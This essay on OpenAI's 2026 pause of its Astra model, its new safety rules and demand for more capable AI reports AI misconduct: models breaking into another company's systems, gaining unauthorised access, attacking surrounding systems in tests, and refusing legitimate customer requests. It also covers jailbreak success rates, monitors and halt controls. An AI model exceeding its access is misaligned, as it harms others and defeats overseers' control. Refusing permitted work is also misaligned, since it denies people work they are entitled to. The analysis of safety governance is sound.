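The most favourable reading is that OpenAI chose safety over speed. Altman told TIME in August that safety mattered more than momentum, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). OpenAI's actions are better evidence. It acted on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level and could have spent weeks debating whether the evidence was sufficient. In its posts on Astra, OpenAI also did not invoke the clause that lets it lower safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model.

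Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed three less flattering motives that cynics might propose: keeping out competitors, cutting spending before a share offering, or running out of computing power. The last two do not fit later events well, because OpenAI paused again after calling off the 2026 offering, and its new monitoring used more computing power. The first is harder to dismiss, because a large company can afford strict safety rules more easily than a small one. But a pause by OpenAI alone gives competitors time to catch up.

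A more plausible self-interested explanation is that continuing had become riskier for OpenAI. It had let its models break into another company's systems, and a second incident would have looked much worse. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The White House was also working on a process for evaluating models before release. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter testing in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause.

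Anthropic faced the same lawmakers as OpenAI and was also preparing to sell shares. It had its own incident too, in which models gained unauthorised access after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. Yet four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The political climate alone therefore wasn't enough to make a company pause. OpenAI's incident was more serious, because its models had broken out, and OpenAI's framework had a rule for a model like Astra.

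The July incident also harmed OpenAI, because the models compromised part of its research systems. A company has ordinary business reasons to stop work that threatens its own network. Those reasons applied much less to sycophancy, which harmed users but not OpenAI's systems. The limits on Astra's hacking abilities are better evidence of restraint, because they mainly protected strangers, and OpenAI could have sold those abilities to legitimate customers.

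Finally, the delay may have been too short to matter. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after disclosing that it was on hold, and Astra still came out in time to threaten Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a positive sign. In her view, slowing down means that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

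By Toner's standard, a pause's length alone doesn't determine whether it was long enough, and OpenAI's published results don't settle whether this one was. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. These figures compare two different models, but to show what the delay achieved, OpenAI would have to compare Astra at launch with Astra in early August.

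The model's refusals also need substantial support from other safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses automated filters and treats suspicious accounts more strictly.

The evidence shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what OpenAI does. The company gave up research time and some sales, inconvenienced customers, and held back a model that had failed its tests. The evidence is much weaker that safety would take priority without a recent accident, or if stopping took months.

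### The rules of November 2026

OpenAI turned some of these decisions into general rules in the document it published on 18 November. The rules require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before general release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

The review before staff use is the more novel of the two. When staff use begins, the model leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Engineers impatient for a stronger assistant now have to wait for the review, which restrains the kind of enthusiasm that spread Claude Code through Anthropic.

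The rules also address September's slow response. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, training now stops automatically. When someone orders a halt, a central control system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds.

It is less clear how much evidence OpenAI will demand. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a model's risks. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because they are harder to make rigorous for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants. A manager in a hurry could accept documentation with little evidence.

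The company's board has some power to prevent that. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, including METR, would also assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. This partly provides the independent oversight Barez asked for, although OpenAI granted the access voluntarily.

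At the end of the month OpenAI proposed that all developers show their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. The first check would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI argued, as Anthropic had, that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. It left the exact threshold open and, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) pointed out, did not say who would verify the results.

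### Staff who don't want a release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and very hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones.

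Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and six days later it paused general release of new frontier models.

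Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees see the models first, and they were pushing in the opposite direction from the engineers who made Claude Code popular inside Anthropic. Executives also have to take them seriously, because a researcher who resigns can work for a rival.

Withholding a model from the public removes only some of the danger. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's accidents in July and September both involved models that the public couldn't use. A company that kept its strongest model in-house could still make some profit by selling more limited products for business, science or mathematics.

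## Whether satisfied users want more capable models

A company that keeps its strongest model in-house gives up little if its customers are content with a weaker one. It gives up a lot if they would have paid for the stronger model or will now buy one from a rival. The usual account of commercial pressure assumes that people who like an assistant want a more capable one. But a satisfied user could want any of four things:

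- more use of the present model;
- a cheaper or faster model;
- a more pleasant model, or an old favourite such as GPT-4o;
- a more capable model, which can do work that the present one can't.

Only the last is a direct reason to build a stronger model. More use of the current model can even delay the next one by using chips needed for training.

Sales figures often combine demand for stronger models with demand for other benefits. For $20 a month, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber gets a stronger model than free users and more use of OpenAI's coding tool (Airefs, 2026), so subscriber counts don't show which of the two people wanted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to Americans beyond what they pay for it. That value comes from models they already have, and it could make them eager for better ones or happy to wait.

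### What businesses pay for

Claude Fable 5 is an unusually good test because in the summer of 2026 it was both the strongest and the most expensive model on sale. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts its price at about $10 per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by), twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Over about a month, Fable made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. These businesses were somewhat more technical than Ramp's usual sample, so Fable's true share was probably lower.

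More than two months after Fable's release, its share of 70,000 companies' spending on Anthropic's tools had levelled off at about 11%, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, citing the Financial Times. Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model launched in late July, had already overtaken it. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier." His firm has invested almost $1 billion in Anthropic, so he had a reason to play down slow sales of its most expensive model.

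Fable's share of all business spending on AI was smaller, at 8.0%, because that total includes what companies pay OpenAI and others. The cheaper Opus 4.8 took 28.0%. These are Ramp's figures for July, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. They seem to cover spending on all AI companies, since the shares of the ten Anthropic models listed add up to only 63%.

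Other obstacles besides price also slowed Fable's adoption. 赵 reported in *AI商业模式遭冲击？* that the US government made Anthropic withdraw the model in June on national security grounds and allowed it back only on 1 July. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data-storage rules, and customers complained that Fable refused legitimate requests. Still, businesses were willing to use OpenAI's best model, Sol, heavily at half of Fable's price. Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI, about four times Fable's share at Anthropic.

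Whether customers are turning away from "the frontier" depends on which models the term covers. Ramp counts the whole Opus line, Fable and Sol, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that their share of tokens peaked at 53% in August and had fallen to 45% by early September. But Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that these models and the new GPT-6 Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. Their share of spending is higher than their share of tokens partly because they cost more per token. So Clements may be right about the single most expensive model, but businesses still spend most of their AI money on models near the top of the range.

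Companies also seem to move to more expensive models as they gain experience. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, found that frontier models make up 25.2% of a company's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100, and 64% by the 21st month. This is some of the best evidence that satisfied customers want more capability. However, only companies that started early can have reached a 21st month, and those may have had more engineers and harder problems from the beginning. Kharazian also defined frontier models here as those costing more than $15 per million output tokens, so the figures show that experienced customers buy expensive models, but not that they always buy the newest.

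Two measures of business use of open-weight models differ widely, partly because one is a share of tokens and the other a share of spending. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reported that these models' share of business tokens on an index from the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Ramp's data puts open-source models at about 1% of business spending, but it leaves out models that companies run on their own machines, and the two firms have different customers. Cheap tokens also add little to total spending. If open-weight tokens cost a twentieth as much as the rest, 30.9% of the tokens would account for only about 2% of the money.

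A company that buys cheap models may still buy strong ones. In June 2026, the median business on platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). These companies seem to use cheap models for routine work while continuing to buy expensive ones.

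Better models may also attract new customers. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* notes that adoption rose quickly in 2025 as models improved a lot, then stalled in November at 45% of businesses. By October 2026 it had reached 56.8%. But models had also become much cheaper by then, so lower prices could explain the growth just as well as better models.

### Who picks the model

Before GPT-5, few ChatGPT users switched to the stronger reasoning models available from a menu. Sam Altman said that on a given day, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had used one (quoted in Willison, 2025). Within days of GPT-5's launch, those shares had risen to 24% of Plus subscribers and 7% of free users. Most of the increase probably came from ChatGPT starting to choose the model automatically, rather than from a sudden change in what users wanted.

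The low starting figures count against the idea that satisfied users always seek more capability, since Plus subscribers had already paid for access. They don't rule it out, because reasoning models were slower, the menu was confusing, and someone who used one only for a weekly hard problem would be counted in the daily figure just one day in seven.

Business users have since moved towards stronger models. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's economists, studies users of the company's two business plans. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose only 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The large models' share of requests therefore grew about two and a half times.

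OpenAI released three new families of models in that period. Its economists checked whether usage grew fastest in departments that do the kind of work GPT-5.6 had improved most at, as measured by a test of professional tasks. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, so differences in improvement would account for about 12% of the differences in growth. With so few departments, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. OpenAI has an interest in showing demand for its best models, but its economists conceded that such tests don't capture everything that influences usage.

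People also give these tools harder work than before. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other office work. They found a nearly tenfold rise between January and mid-2026 in the share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. An automated system estimated the task lengths, and the starting share may have been very small. Still, the rise suggests that people may not know they want a more capable model until they have one.

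Employees using a company subscription usually don't pay for each request, so they can choose the strongest model at no personal cost. Their employers may prefer a cheaper one. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default because these performed well enough. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported that Uber limited its employees' AI use after spending its annual Claude Code budget in four months, and an executive said the spending was getting "harder to justify". An employer may therefore want a smaller bill while its employees want more capability, even if both are satisfied with the product.

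### Opinions about the pace of AI

Surveys include people who use free assistants or none at all. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI technology in the US was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The poll was based on interviews with 2,140 people in late September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

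Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* report similar majorities from earlier in the year, although the questions differed.

| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January, registered voters | The use of AI in the US | 60% | 30% | 6% |
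| Pew Research Center, February, adults | How quickly AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September, adults | The development of AI technology in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In Pew's poll, another 16% said they weren't sure, which may help explain why so few chose the other two answers. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. Because the pollsters found similar results, the main finding is probably not due to question wording alone.

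Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing five surveys. But much of the public is undecided rather than hostile. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority of Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

American opinion is also a poor guide to what most users think. Most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users must live outside the United States. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

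These questions don't cover whether people want their own assistant to improve. A person who worries about jobs or loss of control may still be pleased when ChatGPT gets better at spreadsheets. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026) that she regularly uses AI to create assignments. She was also deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated by the lack of regulation.

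Stewart is only one person, but a University of Pennsylvania survey suggests that she isn't unusual, and that people can think well of AI without wanting it sooner. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Even among those who expected a very positive effect, 43% wanted more regulation, ScienceBlog reported.

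### Users compared with non-users

People who use AI think better of it than people who don't. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves.

People who already liked the idea of AI may be more likely to try it, which would create a gap in opinion between users and non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that opposition will fade as more people try AI. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people are hopeful about AI and 60 are worried. If 30 of the hopeful and 20 of the worried start using a chatbot, and nobody's opinion changes, then 60% of the 50 users will be hopeful, compared with 20% of the 50 non-users. Jobs could also explain part of the gap. A programmer may have more reason to use AI and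 more to gain from it than a truck driver who expects it to replace him.

Young adults use chatbots more than adults overall but are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026), a summary of Pew's February survey, reports that 66% of people aged 18 to 29 used chatbots, compared with 49% of all adults. In the same survey, 48% of the younger group expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 40% overall. Young adults may be reacting to the job market more than to the chatbots.

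Opinion has also worsened as use has spread. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November. Gallup (2026) then found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults now said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports rising use and worsening views. These trends count somewhat against the idea that use produces approval, but they don't show that it produces disapproval, since people were also reading about lost jobs and data centres. Researchers could learn more by giving randomly chosen non-users an assistant for a few months and asking them the same questions before and after.

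### Enthusiasm, expectations and habit

People can also come to want stronger models because of the people around them. Demand for AI among software developers is strong and fairly well measured. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and many developers in METR's later trial no longer wanted to work without AI.

Enthusiasm is probably strongest inside the AI companies. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex. In June 2026, the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much text and code with OpenAI's tools as in November 2025. The people who decide what to build therefore work among some of the heaviest users in the world. They may overestimate how much everyone else wants the next model, though no study has tested this.

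Evidence about workplace expectations is largely anecdotal. Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees' token use after some of them ran throwaway tasks to climb it, Axios reported, and an executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". A company can thus create usage that has little to do with anyone's needs, but nobody knows how common such rankings are. NORC measured a rise in daily use of AI at work, from 15% of Americans in April 2025 to 23% in November, but a count of users can't distinguish people who chose to use AI from those whose managers expected them to.

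A third kind of pressure is the feeling that models always improve, which makes a model that stays the same seem to fall behind. The best measurement of this is the rising share of LM Arena visitors who called both answers bad, even when the models hadn't changed. But these visitors had sought out a website for comparing models, which most people don't do.

People can expect AI to progress without wanting it to. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a public that is anxious about AI but regards its spread as all but inevitable. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "It's going to evolve," and said he could do nothing to control it. If he started using a chatbot, its maker's user count would rise even if he still felt the same way about AI.

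### Whose wishes a company hears

Most users' views may matter little to AI companies, because a small number of customers provide most of the revenue. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. In October, companies in that top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median company spent $16.32.

Suppose that every company in the top 1% wants a more capable model, but only one in ten of the others does. Then about 11% of companies want one, and they provide 82% of the revenue. A manager could therefore conclude that demand for a stronger model is low or high, depending on whether they counted customers or revenue.

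Real large customers are less united than that. In August, the top 1% cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%, although part of the drop may reflect engineers taking holidays, and spending had more than recovered by October. Most of these customers are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, so AI companies hear a lot about coding. Customer service grew from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October, but a model that answers questions about late parcels needs speed and a low price more than greater capability.

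Customers who are satisfied with today's models and buy wherever the price is lowest can still give a company a reason to build a stronger one. Between March and early September, the average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 to 68 cents. A company whose prices fell that far would have to sell 69% more tokens to earn the same amount. So far, growing use has made up for much of the decline. A company can also protect its revenue by releasing a clearly better model, because customers can't yet get an equivalent for less elsewhere. Wealth Professional reported that Anthropic's executives have argued that steady improvement will let the company keep charging a premium.

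People who think AI is moving too fast have no comparable influence as customers. They can stop using an assistant, but the company can't tell them from people who left because of the price, and they can't buy a slower pace of development from any company. But they can influence companies by voting. About eight in ten American adults told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.
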